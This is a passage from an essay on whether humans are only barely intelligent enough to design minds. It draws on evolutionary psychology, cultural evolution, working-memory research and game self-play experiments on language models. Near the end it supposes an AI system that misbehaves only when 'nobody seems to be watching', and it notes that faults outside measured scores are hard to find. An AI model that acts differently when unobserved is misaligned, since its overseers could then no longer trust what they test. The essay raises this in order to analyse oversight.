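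Comparisons between species give mixed evidence that social life drove the evolution of intelligence. Pinker notes that more intelligent species tend to live in larger groups, but they also tend to eat meat and have longer childhoods. In 2017, Alexandra DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Octopuses are also clever, even though they live alone. Social rivalry is therefore probably not the only way intelligence can evolve, although it could still explain why human intelligence took the form it did.

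Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed another social pressure in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argued that explicit reasoning evolved to persuade others and to judge their arguments. This would explain why people favour their own side when they look for reasons but are much more demanding when they judge someone else's.

One experiment they cite used a puzzle about testing a rule. Participants see four cards and have to choose which to turn over to check a claim such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people choose the vowel and the even number. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel on the back of the odd number would refute the rule. About one person in ten solved the puzzle alone, compared with about three-quarters of the groups that discussed it. This is encouraging for science, because much of what scientists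 are supposed to do is look for evidence against a hypothesis, and groups can do this even though most individuals don't. But the method depends on disagreement. If everyone in a research field shares an assumption, nobody has a motive to look for evidence against it.

### How the two came together

Someone can be good at shaping stone and reading people without being able to do physics. Writers who think science is a by-product of these abilities therefore need to explain how people came to apply them to other subjects.

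The archaeologist Steven Mithen argued in *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996) that earlier humans, including Neanderthals, had separate intelligences for tools, animals and social life. They knew how to make fine stone tools and knew a great deal about their prey, but did not design a different weapon for each kind of prey. In his account, the barriers between these intelligences broke down in modern humans, a change he called cognitive fluidity. His evidence includes beads, which are made objects that carry social messages, and an ivory figure from Germany with a human body and a lion's head. He dated the main change to within the last 100,000 years.

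The date is the weak part of the theory. Some African ornaments are at least that old, and archaeologists have since found pigments and possible ornaments at Neanderthal sites. An object's absence from the record is also poor evidence that nobody could imagine it, since Powell's simulations suggest that small, scattered groups can lose skills they once had. Mithen's description of fluid thinking could be right even if such thinking began much earlier than he supposed.

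Pinker gives a more specific account of the mechanism, which he calls metaphorical abstraction. English speakers use the language of movement to describe changes of state and stretches of time. A messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, a light can go from green to red, and a meeting can go from three o'clock to four. Speakers extend the language of force in the same way, so Rose can force a door to open, force Sadie to leave, or force herself to leave.

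The borrowed language is useful because some of the logic carries over with it. A ball that moves from one place to another is now in the second place and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael gives Lisa a book, she now owns it and did not before. If someone forced a door open, it would have stayed shut without the force, and the same kind of inference works for any cause and effect. A position in space resembles the value of a variable, and a push resembles a cause. Pinker regards variables and causes as the basic elements of scientific thinking, so a creature that could reason about movement and force, and apply that reasoning to other things, would already have much of what it needed for science.

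Pinker gives several reasons to doubt that these expressions are dead metaphors, which people learn by heart without noticing the comparison. Children make up metaphors they cannot have heard from adults, such as asking to have "any reading behind the dinner" when they mean after it. In experiments, simple spatial tasks interfere with people's thoughts about time and possession. And one event often reminds adults of another that shares only its structure, as when a man whose barber has not cut his hair short enough remembers a steak that his wife did not cook long enough.

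In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the ability to see such structures is the main difference between humans and other animals. In their view, many animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason about the roles that things play in a system regardless of what they look like. For example, a student can compare an atom to the solar system, even though electrons don't look like planets, because both move around something that attracts them. Several commentaries published with the article disputed how sharp the difference is, but even a difference of degree would matter if science depends on this ability.

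If Penn and his colleagues are right, the ability to map one structure onto another accounts for most of the difference between human and animal minds, and metaphorical abstraction is largely another name for that ability. In that case, it is less clear that science is an accident. Pinker thinks selection favoured metaphorical abstraction because it let people draw inferences about things their original mental models did not cover. On that view, people evolved to apply what they knew to new subjects, and only the application to mathematics and physics was a by-product.

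### How a tracker finds an unseen animal

Louis Liebenberg, who studied hunters in the Kalahari, argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that skilled trackers already reason like scientists. A tracker can follow prints on soft ground, but on hard ground the prints disappear, so the tracker has to guess where the animal was going and then look for signs where they should be if the guess is right. The philosopher Peter Carruthers used Liebenberg's work to argue that the mental abilities needed for science existed long before science began.

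Suppose that a hunter has followed an antelope to a stretch of bare rock. The search might continue like this.

| What the tracker does | The corresponding step in science |
|---|---|
| Notices a blurred print and a bent stem at the edge of the rock | Observation |
| Judges from them that the animal passed that morning and was limping | Inferring an unseen event from its traces |
| Considers that it may have gone to find water or to lie in the shade | Forming rival hypotheses |
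| Works out that an animal going to the water would have crossed a sandy gully | Deriving a prediction |
| Walks to the gully and looks for prints | Running a test that could fail |
| Finds none, and searches towards the shade | Rejecting one hypothesis in favour of another |
| Defends this choice to companions who read the signs differently | Criticism by other experts |

Tracking an animal draws on abilities shaped by both tool use and social life. The tracker must understand how a hoof marks soil and plants, and imagine what a tired, thirsty animal would want. The final step depends on argument.

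Pinker quotes an account of a real hunt that went further. The Yanomamö of the Amazon rainforest can tell that an armadillo is in its burrow from a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They light a smoky fire at the entrance, watch for smoke to find the other exits, and block them. On one occasion the hunters dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then invented an instrument to find out how far the burrow ran. He tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go and twirled it while his companions listened with their ears to the ground and marked where they heard the knot. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the surface to measure the distance, and they found the armadillo at the first attempt.

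Carruthers concluded that foragers lacked only external aids to science, such as writing, mathematics and scientific instruments. The tracking example supports him on the form of the reasoning but less well on its subject matter. Trackers form hypotheses about animals they have seen many times, while physicists may form them about particles that resemble nothing anyone has seen. Trackers also find out quickly who was right, and a wrong guess usually wastes no more than an afternoon. A person could be excellent at this kind of inference when tracking animals and still be bad at it when the objects are unfamiliar and the answers take a long time to arrive.

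### One general ability or many tools

Soares and Yudkowsky think the best evidence that human intelligence is general is that humans have mastered subjects unfamiliar to their ancestors. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* observes that humans now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, although our ancestors rarely had to engineer anything more complicated than a spear. The same capacity lets a person who learns the map of a town find routes that a person who only memorises routes would not know. They suggest that such learning relies on "mental gears" that people can reuse in many situations.

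The economist Robin Hanson gives a different explanation on his blog, Overcoming Bias, comparing the brain to the chemistry of a bacterium. A bacterium that can live in many environments keeps many more enzymes than it needs in any one place, and can combine them in many ways. The spare enzymes take resources to make, but they make it easier for new combinations to evolve. In a computer model Hanson describes, circuits with sixteen logic gates could readily evolve new functions, but circuits with only four could not. He proposes that human brains similarly contain an extra-large set of mental tools and fairly simple ways of searching for useful combinations.

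This account explains some otherwise puzzling facts. People use less of their brains for a task as they get better at it, which makes sense if they begin by trying many combinations of tools and gradually drop the useless ones. They can also recover surprisingly well from brain damage, perhaps because another combination can do the same job.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to a view of this kind in 2015. Its *Four Background Claims* calls it implausible that humans have only a collection of special-purpose modules, because people so readily master subjects their ancestors never encountered. This is a strong reply to anyone who denies that humans have general ability. It has less force against Hanson, who accepts in his blog post that they do and explains it by the number of ways people can combine their tools.

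The remaining disagreement is about how much there is to discover. MIRI argues that human generality evolved within a few million years, so a relatively short list of insights might be enough to build it. Hanson expects AI to improve more gradually, as developers collect many tools that each help a little. A parable in Yudkowsky's own essay on cascades suggests why evolution might favour many special-purpose tools over one general method. Some creatures evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything in their environment, so general addition would help too little to evolve. If human intelligence began like this, something must have made a general method useful enough to evolve, and the ever-changing problems of Pinker's foragers are a good candidate.

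### Teaching mathematics with poker

Researchers cannot repeat human evolution with different problems, but they can train an AI system on a narrow task and see what else improves. Several teams tried this with games in 2025 and 2026.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The same model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. The only feedback was whether it had won, lost or drawn, and this stage of training included no mathematics problems. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

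| Model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Poker alone raised the first model's average to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues also used another AI system to look for patterns of reasoning in the models' games and mathematical solutions. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values, the average result of a choice weighted by how likely each outcome is, in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures depend on one AI system correctly classifying another's reasoning, but the difference between the two patterns is plausible because many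 mathematical problems divide into cases and far fewer involve bets.

The results also fit Humphrey's idea that rivals matter because they improve. Training against random opponents failed. Against a fixed opponent, one model went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its wider progress levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. Self-play kept the games nearly even throughout and produced larger gains.

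However, the models had been trained on a great deal of text before they played any games. The three large gains in the table are all in base models, which had learned to predict text but had little further training in answering questions. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. A likely explanation is that the games taught the base models to use mathematics they had already learned. Human ancestors had no such mathematics to draw on, so the experiment is more like a well-read student learning to think carefully than like evolution.

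A later run also failed to reproduce the large gain in the main result. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on AMC-23, a set of 40 problems from an American mathematics competition. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on the same 4B model, which scored 50% before training and 45% after. That drop is only two problems, and Feng and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

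Feng and colleagues think the difficulty is that rewarding a model for winning reinforces every habit that helps it win. The model may learn that a king beats a queen, which is useless outside poker, or it may learn to list the possible cases and compare their expected values. Their method uses GPT-4 to score how abstract the model's reasoning is and gives more weight to games where the reasoning scores high. With this change the model reached 60% on AMC-23. But this version is a weaker test of whether narrow pressures produce broad ability, because it rewards abstract reasoning directly.

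Games may not be especially good training either. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 26 new games and produced hundreds of variants. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model playing the games, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Training it instead on an equal amount of the larger model's reasoning unrelated to games raised the average to 60.8%, about nine-tenths of the gain. Self-play then added 2.4 points to the game-trained model's average. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports a rise in mathematics scores, from 24.1% to 36.6%, when a model learned from a program that searched ahead through possible moves, but the transfer depended on the model.

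Some of these results look more like Hanson's toolbox than a single general ability. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training on the game Snake helped most with expressions and coordinates, while a game about rotating objects helped with angles and lengths. Training on both improved every category. Results were also uneven among the models that Liu and colleagues trained on one game each. When these models played one another at an unfamiliar dice game, the poker specialist won 91.7% of the time and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

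Other experiments show limits to transfer. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports an average gain of 8.22% in mathematics from training on logic puzzles, but the gains were negligible or slightly negative on the easiest and hardest problems. The hardest problems often needed specialised tricks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics did not readily improve performance in code, science or logic. The largest models got worse at one kind of logic puzzle as training continued. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that rewarding models only for winning games of hidden identity did not reliably make them better at social deduction in general, because the outcome of a game also depends on votes and the other players' actions.

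So narrow training can improve performance well outside the task, at least in systems that already know a lot, but it does not do so reliably. This makes it more believable that human science arose as a by-product, though it does not show that poker, or its ancestral equivalents, could have produced a mathematician from nothing.

### What this means for human designers

People find science unnatural, as we would expect if they do it with abilities that evolved for other work. Pinker notes that in most times and places people have counted only "one", "two" and "many". Without training, their physics resembles the medieval theory that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. They think species have fixed essences and minds are separate from bodies. To learn biology or neuroscience, students have to stop using the intuitive theory that seems to fit the subject and use a different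 one, for instance by treating a living thing as a machine with working parts. Scientific institutions are unnatural too, because people naturally favour relatives and friends and defer to authority, which makes it harder for a research community to discover that its leaders are wrong.

AI may be an especially difficult subject for minds shaped this way. People tend to treat a system that talks as a person with ordinary human motives, and their experience with tools leads them to assume it will do what its makers built it for. A trained network may not fit either description. This supports the claim that humans are poorly suited to designing minds, but it doesn't make that a permanent limit. Physicists eventually gave up the medieval theory of motion, though they had centuries to do it and could keep finding their mistakes by watching how objects moved.

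The pressures of foraging life produced people who could invent calculus, although nothing in that life selected for it. Developers could likewise produce a general mind by rewarding success at tasks that seem much narrower, without understanding which abilities they were creating. Liu and colleagues chose their games deliberately, but they had to search through the models' reasoning afterwards to see what had carried over. Without a correction to the training method, their model also gradually stopped reasoning and just named its moves. They could see that its answers had become shorter, and they could fix the fault. A fault that did not affect anything they measured would have been much harder to notice.

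This possibility lowers B, the minimum ability a species needs to build a smarter-than-human system, much more than it lowers W, the ability needed to build one well. A developer who gets general intelligence by rewarding good scores still has to work out how the system will behave in situations where nobody has scored it.

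## How much is owed to individual brains and how much to accumulated culture

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior of Australia. They had watched local Aboriginal people make bread from an aquatic fern called nardoo, so they ate it too. But nardoo is toxic unless it is properly ground, leached and heated, and both men died. In a lecture on his book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) points out that any local adolescent could find water, hunt and fish there. The explorers had ordinary human brains but lacked knowledge that people had accumulated over some 60,000 years.

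Henrich concludes that humans owe their success to culture rather than intelligence. His view casts doubt on the premise that the limits of human intelligence constrain people when they design minds. Knowledge, tools and institutions have made up for those limits well enough to put people on the moon, so anyone who thinks they cannot do the same in designing minds has to explain the difference.

### A civilisation as the designer

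In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued that no individual could design a mind smarter than their own, because a brain working alone achieves very little. He wrote that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in books, tools and other people, and that only civilisation as a whole could create superhuman AI. On this view, individual intelligence is the wrong measure of whether humans can design such a system.

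Hanson defended a related view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about sudden jumps in AI ability. He thought our ancestors overtook other animals largely because they became able to share innovations, so one person's good idea could spread and last.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding identifies two steps that separate modern humans from chimpanzees. Symbolic language lets people represent and discuss abstract ideas, and cumulative technology lets each generation improve the tools it inherits. He describes both as steps from zero to one, which no machine can repeat because humans have already taken them. He adds that they happened mostly through exchanges between brains, long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

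Vinding also quotes Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds, including more capable ones. If Hanson is right, designers can learn a good deal about a system more intelligent than they are. But general principles about minds may not be enough to predict what a particular trained network will do.

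The LessWrong essay *Limits to Learning* takes an extreme version of the cultural view, calling the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans "small to none". It suggests that a cat's brain could probably be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its connections directly. Nobody can test the claim about cats, but psychologists have compared people with apes.

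### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The best-known comparison of young children and apes is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that young children have special skills for learning from other people and use them to acquire most other distinctively human abilities. If it is true, children too young for school should outperform apes on social tests but not on physical ones. If larger brains make humans better at everything, children should outperform apes on both.

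Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. In the physical tasks, participants tracked a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, compared quantities, or worked out from a noise where the reward was. In the social tasks, they copied a demonstrated solution, followed someone's gaze, or worked out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

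| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tests** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tests** | 74% | 36% | 33% |

This is close to what the cultural hypothesis predicts, but the averages hide a difference in causal reasoning. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. In the fourth, each participant had one chance to reach a reward with a stick, and 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. Without that task, the children's causality score would be 80% and the chimpanzees' 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general,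 including other people's thoughts.

The tests may also be poor at telling species apart. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens on tests modelled on Herrmann's. If monkeys, ravens and apes all score about the same, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that their abilities are equal.

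The most obvious criticism is that the children were toddlers with most of their development ahead of them, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Henrich says that humans, unlike apes, get much smarter between the ages of 2.5 and 25. He credits culture, which gives adults number systems, tens of thousands of words and ideas such as the wheel and the lever. But children's brains also mature during those years, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

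The toddlers had also grown up with culture. They had been talking for about a year and may have been learning from adults for longer. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a proposal that human infants learn to attend to other people because they cannot yet move around. They spend much of their first year watching their caregivers, while young chimpanzees can explore. Even the children's advantage on social tests might therefore come partly from experience.

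### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Henrich argues that people can also develop good technology without knowing why it works. Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this by having French university students try to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start.

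The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in the chain. To measure understanding, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster.

On their last attempts, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour. The fifth students averaged 145.7, not far below the maximum of about 154. Yet the average understanding score hardly changed, from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten.

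In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The theories had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both the weights' distance from the axle and the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel. A research field whose newcomers all learn the same incomplete theory could have the same problem.

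Two later teams disputed the result about understanding. Osiurak's team in Lyon noticed that "no difference" was an option for every pair of wheels but never the right answer. Students who expected it to be right about a third of the time would have lost marks for reasons unrelated to physics. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that when the team removed the option, understanding rose along with speed.

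Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations and were better where the wheels were faster. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were related to neither. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. Participants also started with sensible intuitions about where the weights should go, so they were not searching blindly.

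All three teams found that the wheel improved over the generations, but they disagree about how much people learned along the way. The wheel is an encouraging example for AI only if the measured score captures everything that matters, because the participants saw the wheel's speed after every attempt and the wheel had no hidden faults.

Culture can also deal with hidden faults. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* notes that amounts too small to taste cause serious harm over the long term. Traditional cooks remove the poison by extensive leaching and toasting. A clever newcomer might well skip some of this work, since the food would taste fine without it. But such a tradition probably took generations to develop, and when some people ate badly prepared manioc, others remained unharmed and could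 learn from the mistake.

### Why large brains need something to learn

Culture is useful, yet few species have evolved large brains to take advantage of it. Henrich attributes this to what he calls the start-up problem. A large brain uses a lot of energy, makes birth harder and takes a long time to develop. It makes up for these drawbacks only if it holds enough useful knowledge, and an animal can discover only so much by itself. It could learn more from others, but only if they already know something worth learning.

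*The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* describes the same circular problem. The ability to learn complex traditions is useless until such traditions are common, but they cannot become common until the ability is common too.

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modelled how brain size and knowledge evolve together. They simulated 50 groups that each began with ten individuals and no knowledge. Larger brains could hold more knowledge but raised the risk of death, and individuals could learn by themselves or from others. Knowledge and brain size could drive each other upwards, but only under narrow conditions. For example, copying had to be accurate relative to how well individuals learned alone, and learners needed access to several others who knew different amounts.

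Henrich speculates that our ancestors escaped the trap partly by living on the ground. This would have freed their hands, let them find tools that others had left behind, and exposed them to predators that forced them into larger groups, with more people to copy.

The start-up problem weakens the argument that the first technological species should be close to the minimum. That argument assumes ability was still rising when it reached C, the minimum for civilisation. But Muthukrishna and colleagues think that brain growth ran into biological limits, such as the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads. After that, knowledge kept growing through longer childhoods, specialisation and schooling. If so, human ability stopped rising at a level that depended partly on the size of the pelvis. Pelvis size has no obvious connection with the ability needed for farming, so that level could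 have been well above C.

### Learning how to think

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that people learn some of their ways of thinking from one another. Reading is the clearest case. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved specifically for reading, yet learning to read reorganises part of the brain. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds develop in a similar way. In her account, genes contribute more general advantages, such as greater attention to faces and voices, a more sociable temperament, and better learning and memory.

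A study of deaf people in Nicaragua supports part of this. A new sign language developed there from the 1970s, and its early form had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that adults who had learned this early form were worse than younger signers at predicting what a mistaken person would do. The older signers improved over the next two years as they learned more signs for thoughts and beliefs. This suggests that people need language to develop the skill fully. The skill may still have a specialised genetic basis, as many psychologists think.

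If Heyes is even partly right, human ability (H) can rise without genetic change. In that case, today's AI researchers may be considerably more able than the first farmers, because they grew up with algebra, probability and the habit of testing ideas. They may also be less able than researchers a century from now, who could inherit better ways of thinking about artificial minds.

### Trading brainpower for people and time

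Henrich's strongest evidence that population size matters comes from islands. In a study of ten societies in Oceania, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Tasmania is a more extreme case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of about 4,000. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while people on the nearby mainland had hundreds more. Archaeological evidence suggests that the Tasmanians' ancestors once made some of the missing tools, including tools made of bone.

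Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna found a similar effect in an experiment. People learned to reproduce a picture with complicated image-editing software, then left instructions for the next generation. Some could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone in the groups with five teachers was more skilled than anyone in the groups with one. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews other experiments in which culture accumulated more readily in larger or partly connected groups.

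The historical evidence is less secure than the experimental evidence. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and three other researchers argued that the archaeological record gives little support to the theory that population size drives cultural complexity. Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

If numbers can substitute for brainpower even partly, the minimum ability is different for each population and each length of time. A simple model shows how this works. Let Q be the amount of know-how needed to build something, n the number of inventors in each generation, a the ability of each inventor, and L the share of know-how that disappears between generations. Each generation adds a × n to what it inherits. The stock stops growing when losses equal gains, at a × n / L, so the species can succeed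 only if:

a > Q × L / n

The following figures are invented. Q is 1,000 units in every row, and each species starts with nothing.

| Ability (a) | Inventors (n) | Loss per generation (L) | Limit on know-how | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 2% | 2,000 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 2% | 1,200 | 89 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 2% | 800 | never succeeds |
| 0.4 | 80 | 2% | 1,600 | 49 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 1% | 1,600 | 98 |

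With 40 inventors and a 2% loss, the minimum ability is 0.5. Doubling the number of inventors or halving the loss lowers it to 0.25. The species with an ability of 0.6 succeeds 54 generations later than the one with 1.0, or about 1,350 years later if a generation lasts 25 years. With a head start longer than that, the less able species would arrive first. So we can infer little about a species' ability from its place in the order of arrival unless we also know how many inventors it had, how well it preserved their work and when it began.

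### Whether chimpanzees can be pooled into a physicist

The model assumes that 80 inventors with an ability of 0.4 achieve as much as 32 with an ability of 1.0. Yudkowsky denies that minds add up like this, since no number of chimpanzees working together would amount to one physicist. Some discoveries require a person to hold several ideas in mind at once and see how they fit together. If one necessary step in the example required an ability of 0.7, every species in the table except the first would fail, no matter how many inventors it had or how long it tried.

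Culture can sometimes make a difficult mental step easier by dividing it into parts. Written arithmetic, for example, lets an ordinary child multiply numbers that only a prodigy could multiply mentally. But somebody has to invent the method, and each person who uses it still has to understand their part.

Attempts to raise apes among people also suggest that access to culture is not enough. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee named Gua alongside their infant son for nine months. She matched or outperformed him on some practical tasks but never learned to speak. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people, did better and learned to communicate with symbols. In a test of several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, he responded correctly to 72%, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But no ape has come close to learning algebra, as the girl could go on to do.

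Henrich can accept this, because he thinks evolution made human brains unusually good at learning from others. MacLean (2016) distinguishes how culture has affected our species' collective thinking from how humans became so cultural. Burke and Wills show how much accumulated knowledge matters, but Gua and Kanzi show that a brain has to be able to absorb it. That ability is part of a species' intelligence, so the cultural view does not make C zero.

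People who emphasise culture often infer that a smarter machine would be less formidable than Yudkowsky expects, because it would be only one mind among billions. But an AI system can learn much of humanity's written knowledge during training, and developers can copy it exactly. If L were zero in the example, 40 inventors with an ability of 0.4 would reach 1,000 units in 63 generations, though a species with the same ability and a 2% loss never would. Machine generations could also be much shorter than 25 years.

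*Limits to Learning* replies that machines still have to gather new data by trial and error. The Go program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience within days because it could generate as many practice games as it needed, but data about most of the world is harder to get. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could learn everything at once, though it doesn't rule out an AI learning much faster than people do, particularly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work.

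### The minimum claim with culture included

This weakens the claim that individual humans are only just intelligent enough to build AI. A species with less intelligent members might have built a civilisation, and eventually AI, if it had a larger population, better records or more time. If the demands of childbirth stopped human brains from evolving to be larger, humans could also be well above the minimum intelligence needed by a species with our numbers and history. But there is probably a level of individual intelligence below which no amount of cooperation would be enough, and chimpanzees are evidently below it.

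The claim is easier to defend for civilisations than for individuals. The earlier bound on overshoot applies to civilisations too. Their knowledge grows far faster than brains evolve, but the delay before anyone uses it may be very short, because developers compete to build more powerful systems as soon as they know how. Unless a single breakthrough takes developers far past the threshold, the first civilisation to build a smarter-than-human system will have barely enough knowledge to do it, even if its members are all geniuses.

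A civilisation with inadequate knowledge, unlike a species with inadequate brains, can improve its position within decades if it waits and keeps learning. How much it learns depends partly on how it organises the work. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue in *What Makes Us Smart* (2023) that scientific, legal and political institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by encouraging some ways of reasoning and suppressing others. AI companies that keep their safety research secret do the opposite, because they divide one large community of researchers into several small ones that must each discover the same faults.

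## The measured limits of human thinking and the room above them

A limit on human thinking handicaps AI designers only if it affects their work and a better designer could escape it. Psychologists have measured several such limits fairly well. It is harder to establish how much better another mind could do, and the evidence differs for how fast a mind thinks, how much it can hold at once and how good its ideas are.

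### About four things at a time

Working memory holds the information a person is using, such as the carried digits in mental arithmetic. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the central limit at three to five meaningful items in young adults.

Simple tests give higher figures because people silently repeat the list to themselves and group items into familiar units called chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for anyone who recognises the groups. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented people from silently repeating the words. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned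 together.

Capacity also depends on the material. People can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but can hold only four or five colours in mind, and only one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate about how to define and measure the limit. The exact number hardly matters for a designer, because every estimate is far smaller than the number of parts in an AI system.

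Chunks make expertise possible. An experienced programmer can think of a sorting routine as one thing, while a beginner has to keep track of every line. Working memory therefore limits designers most where nobody has found good chunks yet. This is the case inside a trained network, because training produces billions of interacting, unlabeled numbers.

There is also a limit to how many variables a person can think about together, which Graeme Halford and his colleagues measured in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academics bar graphs and asked them to complete unfinished descriptions of what the graphs showed, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One description might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Here two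 variables, freshness and flavour, interact. If the difference between flavours also depends on whether the cake has icing, three variables interact, and considering them one or two at a time gives the wrong answer.

Accuracy and speed both fell when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five, the participants did no better than chance. This was a small experiment with one kind of puzzle, but the participants had experience with such graphs, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain the result.

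AI developers may face interactions at least this complicated. Suppose a system misbehaves only when the task is long, its instructions conflict, it can run programs, its first attempt has failed and nobody seems to be watching. Engineers can find this fault without picturing the whole interaction, since a computer can test all 32 combinations of five yes-or-no conditions. With 40 candidate conditions, there are about 658,000 ways to choose five and about 21 million settings to test. Testing them all may still be possible if each test takes little computing time. But the search covers only conditions that somebody thought to list, and understanding the cause may again require thinking about all five together.

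### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second.

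Slow fingers are not the explanation, because tasks that depend mainly on perception or memory give similar figures.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft, a fast computer game | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
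| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The card figure comes from a champion who studied a deck for 12.74 seconds. A deck can be in 52! different orders, or about 2^226, so remembering the order takes 226 bits. Dividing that by 12.74 seconds gives 17.7 bits per second.

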